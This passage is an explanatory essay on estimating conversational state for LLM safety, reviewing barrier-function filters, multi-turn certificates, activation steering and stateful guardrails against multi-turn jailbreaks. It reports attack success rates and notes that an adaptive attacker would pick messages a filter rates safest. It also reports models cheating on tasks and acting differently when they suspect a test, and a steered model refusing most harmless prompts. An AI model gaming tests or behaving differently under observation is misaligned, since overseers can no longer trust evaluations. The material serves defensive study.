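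Dropping the first column of H instead of the last gives the same table one turn later, [1 0.68; 0.68 0.52]. This shifted block equals OAQ, so

A = O⁻¹ [1 0.68; 0.68 0.52] Q⁻¹.

If O is the whole block and Q is the identity matrix, the result is A′, B′ and C′. Ho-Kalman normally divides the singular values equally between O and Q, which gives a third set of coordinates with the same poles. For larger tables, O and Q aren't square, so the procedure uses a generalized inverse.

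Older theory showed that such estimates converge as the data become infinite. Finite-sample theory bounds the error after a given number of observations. Oymak and Ozay assume a stable system with random inputs that don't depend on one another. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error in their estimated responses is at most about

(noise / input strength) × √(Tp/N),

where N is the number of observations, T is the number of past turns in the regression, and p is the number of values that describe each input. Halving this bound takes four times the data. If the service encoded each message as 1,000 numbers and looked back 12 turns, Tp would be 12,000, and it would need well over 12,000 turns for a useful estimate. The bound also relies on stability, because events more than T turns old must have faded. A rule such as "ask before each deletion" doesn't fade.

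The service also doesn't know n. Zheng, Jedra and Proutière (2025), in *Minimal Order Recovery through Rank-Adaptive Identification*, estimate n by counting the singular values above a threshold, which they lower as data accumulate. The toy block has singular values of about 2.54 and 0.14, so a threshold of 0.3 would give an estimate of one. In a simulated system with five hidden numbers, the estimate settled at five after about 5,000 samples, with measurement noise only a tenth as strong as the input.

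The number of samples the guarantee requires grows with the inverse square of the smallest singular value, so a direction ten times weaker takes 100 times as many samples. A remark that matters only for one later question is likely to correspond to a weak direction. Under the guarantee, the estimated order is very unlikely to be too high, but it can stay too low until the service has collected many samples. A low estimate may therefore mean only that the service has too little data.

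### What makes a system hard to learn

The poles determine how long a distressed remark continues to affect the risk. Sun and Wang prove that, for a record of length T, the error in the poles shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/(2n)), ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving this error bound therefore takes 2^(2n) times as much data, which is 1,024 times for n = 5 and about a million times for n = 10. Halving the bound for the matrices takes only four times as much.

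The difference arises because a small error in a matrix can move its eigenvalues a long way. The three-slot shift register from earlier has the matrix [0 1 0; 0 0 1; 0 0 0], and all its poles are zero. If an estimate puts 0.001 in the bottom left corner, the poles satisfy λ³ = 0.001, so they lie 0.1 away from zero. With n slots, an error of ε in that corner moves them by the nth root of ε. When the poles are far apart, as 0.8 and 0.2 are, they move roughly in proportion to a small error, so the guarantee is too pessimistic for many systems.

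An upper bound on error can't prove that learning is difficult. Sun and Wang write that, for a fixed number of inputs and outputs, the number of samples must grow faster than any power of n to maintain a fixed accuracy. They derive this from their own upper bound, so it shows how much data their guarantee requires. Another analysis or method might need less.

Proving difficulty takes a lower bound that holds for every method. Tsiamis and Pappas (2021), in *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn*, prove one for a class of systems in which noise reaches some coordinates only indirectly. In their example, the coordinates form a chain, and each one weakly drives the next. A disturbance at one end has almost vanished by the time it reaches the other, so the data say very little about the last link. To estimate A within ε with probability 1 − δ, any method needs at least

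N ≥ 4^(n−3) / (3ε²) · log(1/δ)

samples for the hardest system in the class. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 1,600 samples for n = 5 and 1.6 million for n = 10. This holds even if the learner can see the whole state, which makes the problem much easier than the one the service faces.

Tsiamis and Pappas also show that some large systems are easier to identify. The number of samples grows only polynomially with n if noise or inputs reach every coordinate directly or through a short chain. In chats, a long chain of events could similarly make a state hard to observe. If a dangerous state arises only after five particular events in a row, and each happens a quarter of the time, about one chat in 1,000 reaches it. A tester can skip the chain by writing all five events into the context, since the model's state is its context. Jedra and Proutiere (2019), in *Sample Complexity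 Lower Bounds for Linear System Identification*, derive lower bounds on the number of samples for particular systems instead of the hardest one in a class, but calculating such a bound requires knowing the system.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Identification with Orthogonal Basis Functions*, prove a lower bound on the number of samples needed to identify the poles themselves. For any stable system of the kind they study, they construct another with entirely different poles and nearly the same outputs. The number of samples needed to tell the two apart grows exponentially with n, for example as 1.81^n if the poles can lie anywhere between −0.999 and 0.999. The exponent is smaller for systems with several inputs and outputs.

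This difficulty matters less for a service that only needs predictions, because two models that are so hard to tell apart will predict nearly the same outputs for inputs like those in the data. Li and colleagues use this by choosing the poles in advance and fitting only the remaining coefficients. In a simulation of heat spreading through a plate, 15 well-chosen poles closely approximated a system with 100 coordinates. But Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard*, prove that learning to stabilize a system with fewer inputs than coordinates can also take exponentially many samples.

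### Logs that leave a state untested

The deletion assistant is closer to a switched system, in which each event selects its own update matrix. *A finite-sample bound for identifying partially observed linear switched systems* (Rácz, Petreczky and Daróczy, 2025) extends Ho-Kalman to such systems and proves that the error from a single record of length N is at most proportional to 1/√N. The proof assumes that the learner sees every switch and knows n. The switches must be independent random draws that don't depend on the inputs or the noise. The inputs and noise must be random, independent over time and bounded, and the effect of the past must die away under every sequence of switches.

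Conversations violate most of these assumptions. Users confirm deletions because the assistant has just asked, so the events aren't independent draws. The effect of a standing rule also never fades. Rare events make the guarantee much weaker. If the rarest type of event has probability p, the bound on the error in the estimated responses grows as p^(−(2n+1)). For n = 3, reducing p from 10% to 1% multiplies the bound by 10 million, and offsetting that would take 10^14 times as much data. The real error may be much smaller than the bound, but no method can learn what an event does from logs in which it hardly ever happens.

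The data must also contain the right combinations of events, a requirement that control engineers call excitation. Rácz and colleagues give an example of a system with two modes and an unknown number a. If the system stays in either mode, its inputs never affect the output. The value of a can be determined only if the system receives an input in mode 2, stays there for another step, and then switches to mode 1. Testing each mode separately would therefore reveal nothing about a, however many tests were run. Similarly, testing distressed remarks and medicine questions separately may reveal nothing about how a model responds when a conversation contains both.

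For the deletion rule, the missing combination can be a confirmation followed by two deletions. Without it, the logs aren't enough to distinguish the state with no rule from the state with a rule and an unused confirmation, because the two differ only in whether a second deletion in a row is allowed. A simpler model with two states fits all these logs perfectly: a deletion breaks the rule if the user's latest relevant message was "ask before each deletion", and is fine if that message was a confirmation or there was no relevant message. This model treats one confirmation as permission for every deletion that follows, and more logs of the same kind wouldn't correct it.

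A well-behaved assistant makes this gap more likely because it asks again before the second deletion. The logs with the fewest breaches may therefore be the least useful for learning what counts as a breach. The service needs test sessions that include the second deletion, in a folder that contains nothing valuable.

### A filter hides what it prevents

A safety filter creates similar gaps. If it blocks every turn with a risk score above 0.8, the logs contain neither replies to those turns nor what the users would have written next. The operator can't tell from these logs whether the filter prevented harm or only annoyed people.

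Gentler interventions have a subtler problem. Suppose the risk score y follows

y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·u(t) + noise,

where u(t) is the strength of a safety reminder, and the software always sets u(t) = −0.5·y(t). The minus sign means that the reminder is supposed to lower the risk. Substituting it gives

y(t+1) = (a − 0.5b)·y(t) + noise.

The logs therefore determine only a − 0.5b. If risk halves each turn in the logs, a could be 0.9 and b 0.8, in which case the reminders cause most of the drop. But a could also be 0.5 and b zero, in which case the risk would halve without the reminders.

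The service can solve this by adding a known random signal to the control, so that u(t) = −0.5·y(t) + e(t). It can then estimate b from the effect of e on the next score. Li and colleagues assume such a signal and note that it makes a linear system identifiable under feedback if the signal is varied enough, the controller is linear and the whole loop is stable. The service could randomly vary the wording or timing of its reminders, within limits that its staff consider safe for every student. It shouldn't randomly withhold help from students who may be in danger.

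For blocked turns, the software can still have the model write a reply, withhold it from the user, and send it to a judge. This supplies the missing data for the narrow boundary, which includes only the model. It doesn't show how the user would have reacted, so the service needs simulated users or trained volunteers for the wide boundary.

The filter also changes which conversations last long enough to study. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are distressed and the filter ends 90 of their chats before turn 12. Of the 910 chats that remain, 10, or 1.1%, involve a distressed user. If an operator estimated the risk at turn 12 from these logs and then loosened the filter, more distressed users would reach turn 12 than the estimate assumed.

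### Bounds on failures nobody has seen

Even if the sample is right, harm may be too rare to appear in it. Suppose N independent conversations contain no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

| Independent conversations without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
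|---|---|
| 9 | 28.3% |
| 27 | 10.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

If a test of 3,000 independent chats finds no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%, or 100 failures a day for a service with 100,000 daily chats. If the 3,000 chats are instead 100 repeats of each of 30 scripts, and the script alone determines whether the model fails, the test has only 30 independent observations and the bound rises to 9.5%.

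The same arithmetic limits the same-state test. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a history that leads to harm 2% of the time and one that does so 1% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 2,300 continuations of each. For rates of 0.2% and 0.1%, the number rises to about 23,500. Running this many continuations is feasible for one important pair of histories, but doing so for thousands of pairs would take a lot of computation.

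In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues studied how far an assistant comes to endorse a user's unsupported beliefs over 12 turns. They wrote nine synthetic personas and ran each one under three policies, which gave 27 conversations. The policies were an intervention repeated at intervals ("periodic grounding"), a single safety instruction that gave the assistant a persona, and no intervention. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 then scored each conversation from −1 to 4.

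Periodic grounding lowered the average score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73). Periodic grounding and the single instruction did not differ clearly (−0.03 points, interval −0.20 to 0.18). The researchers removed the interventions from the transcripts before scoring, but a simple classifier still identified the policy from the assistant's text 56% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The style of the replies may therefore have influenced the judges.

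Nine personas can be enough for this comparison because every conversation contributes a score and each persona serves as its own control, but they are far too few to rule out rare failures. The 10.5% in the table is the upper bound on the failure rate that 27 independent conversations would give if none failed. It isn't a finding of the pilot, which reports average scores rather than failure counts. The pilot's 27 conversations weren't independent, since each persona appears three times, and each policy had only nine. Nine conversations without a failure would give an upper bound of 28.3%, and even that would apply to users only if the personas were a random sample of them.

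An operator that can read logits can calculate the probability of a particular harmful sentence directly instead of counting how often it appears, even if the model would write it only once in a million replies. But a harmful answer can take countless forms, and the operator has to think of them. Using 1,000 test questions to forecast the worst of a million real ones also requires an assumption about how quickly questions become rarer as they become riskier, and the 1,000 questions can't test that assumption for the rarest, riskiest questions.

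### When the tests stop resembling use

All these bounds assume that future conversations come from the same source as the sample. Users who look for weaknesses break that assumption. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Someone who learns from each refusal probably has a higher chance.

A model update can also make earlier test results unreliable. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post that its author describes as very tentative, reports a test of two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable on a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding a line that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior reduced cheating from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1 and from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2. A tester who had measured the line's effect on Fable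 5.1 would have badly underestimated its effect on Fable 5.2.

The same result illustrates a sampling problem. The context is the model's state, so a conversation that looks like a test is in a different state from one that doesn't. If every test contains some clue that it is a test, no number of tests can show with certainty how the model behaves in conversations without the clue. This is a failure of excitation, as with the logs that had no second deletion, but here the tester may not know what the clue is.

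Models do seem to act on such clues. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which reviewers examined the model's internals. A judge concluded that in 43% of transcripts the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behavior. Discarding the affected transcripts wouldn't solve the problem, because the rest may come from different kinds of scenarios.

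Models don't always behave better when they suspect a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar production situations, where an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but stating an objective for the test moved the scores substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct.

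These results differ from peralice's for Fable 5.2, which changed its behavior after a line that mentioned only a benchmark of agent behavior. Both findings can be right, because the models and tasks were different. An operator would have to measure the gap between test results and behavior in actual use for its own model and task, and again after an update. It can't apply a standard correction, because test results may be too optimistic in one case and too pessimistic in another.

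Monitoring real use avoids artificial test scenarios. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring, simulated deployment and adversarial audits alongside fixed tests. But monitoring depends on the properties that AISI found to be weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

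The homework service can make its matched pairs of chats more realistic by copying real chats, with the students' consent and without their names, and removing the remark in turn 8 from one copy of each. Most of the model's input would then be text from ordinary use, although the edit might look unnatural.

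## Safety control built on an estimated state

Despite these difficulties, several research groups have built safety controls for language models on an estimated state. Most use a barrier function, a function of the state whose sign shows whether the system is in a safe region. The controller must keep the system inside that region. Control engineers have used barrier functions for adaptive cruise control and for robots that work near people, where they know the state or can measure it. In a conversation the state has to be estimated, so the accuracy of the estimate limits how reliable the barrier function can be.

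### Barriers and invariant sets

A set of states is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it stays inside it. The states that are safe right now often don't form such a set. Suppose a risk score x is a complete state, harm occurs when x exceeds 1, and

x(t+1) = 1.5 x(t) − u(t), with u(t) between 0 and 0.4.

The risk score x grows by half each turn, and a safety reminder of strength u lowers it by up to 0.4. At x = 0.9 no harm has occurred yet, but the controller can no longer prevent it, because even with the strongest reminder each turn the score rises to 0.95 and then to 1.025. At 0.8 the strongest reminder keeps the score constant, since 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, and below 0.8 it lowers the score. The controller can therefore prevent harm only if it acts while x ≤ 0.8, and b(x) = 0.8 − x is a barrier function for that region.

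Engineers usually also limit how fast the system may approach the edge. A common rule is

b(x(t+1)) ≥ (1 − γ) b(x(t)),

where γ is between 0 and 1. If γ = 0.5 and the score is 0.6, then b is 0.2, so the next b must be at least 0.1 and the next score at most 0.7. Without a reminder the score would be 0.9, so the controller needs a reminder of strength 0.2 or more. Each turn ends inside the region, so the next turn starts there, and the guarantee holds for a conversation of any length.

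This argument fails if x isn't a state. Suppose two chats both have a score of 0.7, so the barrier function has the same value for both, but in one of them the risk doubles each turn because of something the user said at turn 8. With the strongest reminder, the ordinary chat's score falls to 0.65, while the other's rises to 1.0 and, a turn later, to 1.6.

### A filter with a learned state

Hu, Robey and Liu (2026), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, apply this idea to whole conversations. A small pretrained text encoder turns each message into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. Two neural networks, f and g, then link the messages:

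x_k = f(x_{k−1}, u_k)
z_k = g(x_k, u_k).

Here u_k is the embedding of the user's k-th message, z_k is the embedding of the reply, and x_k is the state, which also has 768 numbers and starts at zero. The researchers trained f and g to predict the embeddings of GPT-3.5's replies in about 5,300 conversations with attack programs.

The state meets the update condition by design, because f needs only the old state and the new message. The prediction condition is more doubtful, because the update leaves out the model's reply. The same user messages can lead to a refusal at turn 3 in one chat and a partial answer in another, yet x is the same in both. The state therefore records what the user has asked for and omits what the model has already revealed. Hu and colleagues assume that the random draw of the replies doesn't affect the embeddings or the states. They also use the networks trained on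 GPT-3.5 for every other model, so a chat with GPT-5 and a chat with Llama have the same state if the users typed the same words. A same-state test with identical user messages and different sampled replies would show how much leaving out the replies affects prediction, but the paper doesn't include one.

A third network predicts how a judge model would score the next reply, from 1 to 5, before the language model writes it. Only a 5 counts as harmful. The safety predictor is

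h(x_{k−1}, u_k) = P(5) − max(P(1), P(2), P(3), P(4)).

If the network assigns a 30% probability to a score of 5 and a 40% probability to the most likely safe score, then h is −0.1. The software blocks the message if h + η ≥ 0, where η is a threshold the operator chooses.

The table shows the share of 200 harmful goals that three families of multi-turn attack achieved, without and with the filter. The first four rows use a threshold of 0.001.

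| Model | First family | Second family | Third family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (January 2024) | 58.5% → 4.0% | 56.0% → 23.5% | 78.5% → 37.5% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 60.0% → 3.5% | 56.5% → 26.0% | 72.5% → 32.5% |
| o1 (December 2024) | 51.0% → 9.0% | 44.5% → 28.0% | 53.0% → 21.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 20.0% → 4.0% | 21.5% → 12.0% | 9.5% → 4.5% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 35.5% → 4.0% | 35.0% → 15.0% | 32.5% → 10.5% |
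| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 54.0% → 11.0% | 37.0% → 30.0% | 25.0% → 13.5% |

The filter helped in every case, including with models not used to train it, but it also blocked many harmless questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-3-8B scored 66.0% without the filter, 64.5% with a threshold of zero and 46.7% with a threshold of 0.001. The test counted blocked questions as wrong answers, so the stricter filter blocked about 29% of the questions the model would have got right, which is probably too many for a homework service. Scores on a test of multi-turn helpfulness fell much less, from 7.96 to 7.42 out of 10, possibly because the MMLU questions were less similar to the training conversations.

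A threshold of 0.001 has such a large effect because many predictions lie very close to zero. In one sample conversation with GPT-3.5, the first five messages had h values of −0.557, −0.623, −0.0010, −0.0011 and −0.217. The message that then drew a harmful reply had a value of +0.0002. Hu and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.0005 as a compromise, which would put Llama's knowledge score between 56% and 60%.

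### What the theorem covers

The barrier function in this system is the worst case of the predictor over a set U of possible next messages:

φ(x) = max h(x, u) + η, over all u in U.

A negative φ(x) means the predictor rates every message in U as safe to answer. By the theorem, the model is "invariantly safe" if φ is negative at each turn's starting state and at every state that a message in U could lead to.

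The theorem is about f and h, and it applies to the language model only if both are accurate. One step of the proof treats a reply as safe whenever the predictor gives a safe score a higher probability than a harmful one, which requires a predictor that never makes a mistake. The set U is meant to contain all reasonable next messages, which nobody can list. For training, Hu and colleagues assume that the attack programs' messages are the worst ones in U. In use, the software evaluates h only for the message that has arrived instead of computing the maximum over U, so it is a classifier with some memory, not a barrier check.

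A barrier may also be the wrong tool for a filter that can block any message. In the one-dimensional example, the controller had to act early because its reminders were weak. A filter that can block any message can wait for the harmful request and only has to recognize it. Looking ahead is more useful when blocking itself does harm, as it might if the service refused to talk to a distressed student.

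The paper also leaves unclear how much the state contributes. Its ablations, tests with one part removed or changed, cover the encoder and the training losses. Dropping the one-turn-ahead loss raised the first attack family's success on GPT-3.5 from 13.5% to 38.5% at a threshold of zero. No ablation removes the state and leaves the predictor with only the latest message. One result suggests that such a predictor might do well. The filter cut GPT-4o's failures from 71% to 15% against attacks that compress a whole conversation into a single message. The state is still zero when the first message arrives, so the predictor relied only on that message.

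The paper's test against an attacker who adapts to the filter is weak because the attack program picked the messages the filter rated most dangerous. Someone trying to get past the filter would pick the ones it rated safest.

An independent comparison was less favorable. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) tested the filter on Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, against seven families of attack. The average attack success rate fell from 74.9% to 50.6%. The rate dropped to 7.5% for two families, from 45.0% and 86.7%, but fell much less for three others (90.8% to 85.8%, 98.3% to 87.4% and 80.8% to 74.2%). One would expect this pattern if the learned state captured the style of some attacks better than it captured risk. Miah and colleagues were comparing the filter with their own defense, so they had little reason to tune the filter carefully.

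The paper's own defense is a fine-tuned model that rereads the whole conversation before each reply and writes an assessment of the user's possible intentions. It cut the average attack success rate to 14.5% and fully answered 93.3% of harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts, compared with 87.5% for the filter. Its training data came from five of the seven attack families, but it also had the lowest attack success rates on the other two, at 20.0% and 19.2%. The defense works from the token history, which an operator normally has, without compressing the conversation.

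### A certificate for many turns

A certificate is a proven lower limit on safety. In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) try to certify the probability that every turn of a conversation stays safe, even if the user adapts each message to the conversation so far. They start from the fact that if each turn is safe with a probability of at least p, whatever came before, then k turns are all safe with a probability of at least p^k. With p = 0.95, the guarantee is 0.60 for ten turns, 0.36 for 20 and 0.08 for 50. An operator that wanted a 90% guarantee could allow only two turns.

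The state s_t is the embedding of the entire conversation so far. The framework assumes that

s_t = T(s_{t−1}, u_t, r_t),

where u_t is the user's message, r_t is the reply and T is a fixed function. It also assumes that the chances of different replies depend on the past only through s_{t−1}, and that the embedding alone determines whether the conversation is safe. These are strong versions of the update and prediction conditions. The paper assumes them without a same-state test.

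Two histories with the same embedding are enough to violate the assumptions. The experiments use the encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which by default reads only the first 256 word pieces. Suppose two sessions with a file assistant share their first 256 word pieces, and after that only one user adds "ask before each deletion". At the default setting, the two embeddings are identical. Both users then write "clear out this folder", and both assistants delete the files without asking and reply "done". The old embedding, the message and the reply are the same, so T gives the same new state for both sessions. That state would have to be both safe and unsafe, because only one assistant has broken a rule.

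An encoder that read the whole conversation would rarely give different sessions identical embeddings, but it could still place the two sessions very close together. The method treats nearby embeddings alike because it sorts them into four clusters and estimates safety from 100 samples per cluster.

The formula p^k can mislead if p is a cluster's average safety rate. Suppose 90% of the histories in a cluster never lead to an unsafe reply, while in the other 10% every reply has a 50% chance of being unsafe. A tester who samples from the cluster will find that 95% of replies are safe, so the formula gives a 60% chance that a conversation stays safe for ten turns. If ordinary users are spread over the cluster in the same proportions and stay in the same group, about 90% of their conversations will stay safe that long. But if an attacker can reach the bad histories at will, the attacker's conversations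 will stay safe for ten turns only 0.1% of the time. The formula is valid if p is the lowest safety rate of any history, and in that case it doesn't need a state.

### The persistence condition

Liu and colleagues hope to improve on p^k with a condition they call safety persistence. They define a state's margin as its distance from the unsafe region. A system is (α, β)-persistent if, from every safe state and for every allowed message,

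P(next state is safe and keeps at least 1 − α of the margin) ≥ β.

If a system meets this condition, the probability that all k turns are safe is at least β^k. The proof multiplies the probabilities turn by turn, as before. This bound is higher than p^k whenever β is greater than p, and the paper illustrates the gain with β = 0.98 and p = 0.9.

But β can never be greater than p, because being safe and keeping most of the margin is at most as likely as being safe. If the first has a probability of at least 0.98 from every state, so does the second, and p is at least 0.98 too. No system can therefore have the values in the illustration. In the experiments, the estimates for Llama 2 were 0.79 for β and 0.78 for p, and the difference must come from how they were estimated. The persistence condition might still help detect conversations that are getting closer to being unsafe, but it can't produce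 a better certificate than p^k.

The clusters might also allow a higher bound for conversations with few switches, if turns within a cluster are safer than turns that switch clusters. In the paper's example, a turn is safe with probability 0.98 within a cluster and 0.7 during a switch. With three switches in 20 turns, the bound is 0.98^17 × 0.7^3, or about 0.24, which is about twice the 0.12 obtained with p = 0.9 for every turn. But the user decides when to change the subject, and with ten switches the bound falls to 0.02.

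The experiments cover six models from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4o had the highest certified values, 0.55 for five turns and 0.32 for ten. In scripted conversations that became gradually more harmful, it stayed safe 78% of the time over five turns and 62% over ten. Llama 2's certified value for 20 turns was 0.02, and it stayed safe in 22% of the tests. Measured safety was above the certified value for every model and length. This is weak evidence that the assumptions hold, because the certified values were so low that even a badly flawed method could have passed.

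The formal guarantee also covers only messages within five character edits of a reference message, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. Inserting "not " takes four edits, so the guarantee covers some messages with the opposite meaning, but it excludes nearly every paraphrase. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover attacks based on meaning. It also wouldn't cover the question about the medicine at turn 12 unless the student used almost exactly the reference wording.

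### Steering the activations

A developer, or an operator that runs its own model, can put the barrier inside the network. In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) use the hidden activation vector h_t at layer 20 for the newest token as the state. They train a small neural network, b, to give positive values for activations from safe responses and negative values for those from unsafe ones. In training, they label every token of an unsafe response as unsafe, even if the response's first few words are harmless.

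The software checks b at every token. If the value is negative, it replaces h_t with h_{t−1} + u, where u is the vector closest to the model's own step, h_t − h_{t−1}, that satisfies

∇b(h_t) · u + α b(h_t) ≥ 0.

The gradient ∇b is the direction in which b rises fastest, and α sets the strength of the correction. In one dimension, let b(h) = 1 − h, and suppose the activation moves from 0.8 to 1.1. Then b is −0.1 and its slope is −1. With α = 0.01, the condition becomes u ≤ −0.001, so the software changes 1.1 to 0.799, in effect cancelling the step. Computing the correction from its exact formula takes only 2.4 milliseconds per steered token on a small model. Unlike activation capping, which sets its limit along a single fixed direction, this method can use a curved boundary.

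The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, without and with steering. The middle column is an average over nine attack methods that also supplied training data. The last column shows an attack that adapts to the defended model and was not used in training.

| Model | Nine known methods | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B (2024) | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% |
| Ministral-8B (2024) | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% |
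| Llama-2-7B (2023) | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B (2024) | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% |

According to the accompanying theorem, the safe region is "locally forward invariant", meaning activations inside it stay there under a simplified model in which the controller alone determines how they change from one token to the next. In a real transformer, a single activation vector isn't a state, and correcting it doesn't change the cached vectors of earlier tokens. Rechecking b at every token makes up for some of this. Tran and colleagues state that the guarantee depends on the learned barrier capturing the intended safety property, and that it applies to activations, not strictly to the generated text.

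The software enforced its condition on Gemma too, yet about half of the adaptive attacks succeeded (last column). In most of those cases, the barrier probably rated the activations as safe even though the text was harmful. The Gemma figure is very uncertain, with a spread of 23 percentage points between runs.

At this strength, knowledge scores barely changed, but Qwen2's score on school mathematics problems fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. With α = 1, the same model refused 77% of harmless prompts in a test of overcaution. Each attack was a single prompt, so the results don't show whether the barrier keeps working over many turns. Since the meaning of an activation reading can change during a conversation, a boundary that works at turn 1 may be in the wrong place by turn 12.

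### Adding up risk over a session

Another approach gives up on controlling the state and simply keeps a running score. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, track three signals. S₁ measures how far the topic has drifted from the start of the session. S₂ measures how much sensitive information the assistant has revealed about each person or organization, and it rises faster as a profile nears completion. S₃ measures whether the assistant's refusals have become less frequent over the last six turns. After rescaling S₁ and S₃ to lie between 0 and 1, the simplest version adds them up:

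score = 0.35 S₁ + 0.45 S₂ + 0.20 S₃.

Values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 give a score of 0.45, the suggested level for a warning. A more advanced version feeds these signals and five other features of each turn into a small recurrent network, which updates its own record of 256 numbers. This record isn't complete either, because computing the next turn's signals also requires a summary of the conversation and a list of the information revealed so far.

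The researchers tested both versions on artificial eight-turn sessions and paired each type of harmful session with harmless sessions on similar topics. They report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | AUROC on 240 artificial sessions |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the three signals | 0.598 |
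| Network that sees each feature's highest value, without the order of turns | 0.787 |
| Recurrent network | 0.993 |
| GPT-4o-mini reading the whole transcript | 1.000 |

Comparing the second and third rows is the closest any of these papers comes to testing whether a running state helps. The gap between them suggests that the order of events carries useful information, although sessions built from templates may make order unusually informative. It doesn't show that the 256 numbers are sufficient. On 972 three-turn sessions, with attacks written by people and harmless chats from real users, the recurrent network's AUROC fell to 0.919. Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier that reads the full transcript, scored 0.997, but Llama Guard 3, another such classifier, scored only 0.695.

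New types of harm are a bigger problem. When Mishra and colleagues trained a variant of the network on four types of harmful session and tested it on a fifth, its average AUROC was about 0.65. They also prove some simple properties of the signals, for example that S₂ never falls if every turn reveals something new, but they say these "are not detection guarantees".

The three signals would probably miss the problem in the homework chat. The topic drifts when a student mentions not sleeping, but also when a student moves from an essay to chemistry. The assistant has revealed nothing sensitive, and it never refused anything, so its refusals can't have become less frequent. The remark that matters came from the user, and the score doesn't measure what users reveal.

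### Whether a risk score is enough

There is a good case for using a risk score that isn't a state. If the operator keeps the full transcript, its software can recompute the score at every turn, so the score doesn't need to meet the update condition. It also doesn't need to predict all future turns, as long as it flags enough of the dangerous replies early enough and without too many false alarms, which the operator can measure on its own traffic. The filter that Hu and colleagues built prevented more than nine in ten of the first family's successful attacks on GPT-3.5, and the doubts about its theorem don't change that result. An imperfect score can also trigger something milder than a block. The homework service could use one to decide which chats a staff member reads first, and a false alarm would take up only a few minutes of that person's time.

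A measured success rate describes only the conversations in the test. A claim about every conversation over many turns needs something that carries over from each turn to the next. This can be a state or, as in the theory of approximate information states, a limit on the estimate's error.

The one-dimensional example shows what such a limit costs. Suppose the next score can exceed its predicted value by at most e. The controller can defend the region x ≤ c if

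1.5c − 0.4 + e ≤ c, which gives c ≤ 0.8 − 2e.

With an error of up to 0.05, the controller has to keep the score at or below 0.7 instead of 0.8. With an error of up to 0.2, the limit is 0.4, and the service would intervene in many harmless chats. With an error of up to 0.4, the limit is zero, so the guarantee allows no risk. The estimate can therefore be imperfect, but e has to be its worst-case error. Nobody has measured or proved a worst-case error for any of these four systems in real conversations.

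A guarantee is possible for the deletion rule because its three classes are an exact state. If the software tracks the class and blocks forbidden deletions, the guarantee holds however long the conversation runs. The remaining uncertainty is whether the software correctly recognizes that a message states the rule or confirms a deletion. The operator can remove most of that uncertainty by replacing free text with a settings switch and a confirmation button.

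The homework service has no such classes for the question about the medicine. It can still have a model reread the whole chat before each sensitive answer, and it can pass worrying chats to a person. It can also publish how often its checks miss a problem in realistic tests and how many independent chats that figure is based on.
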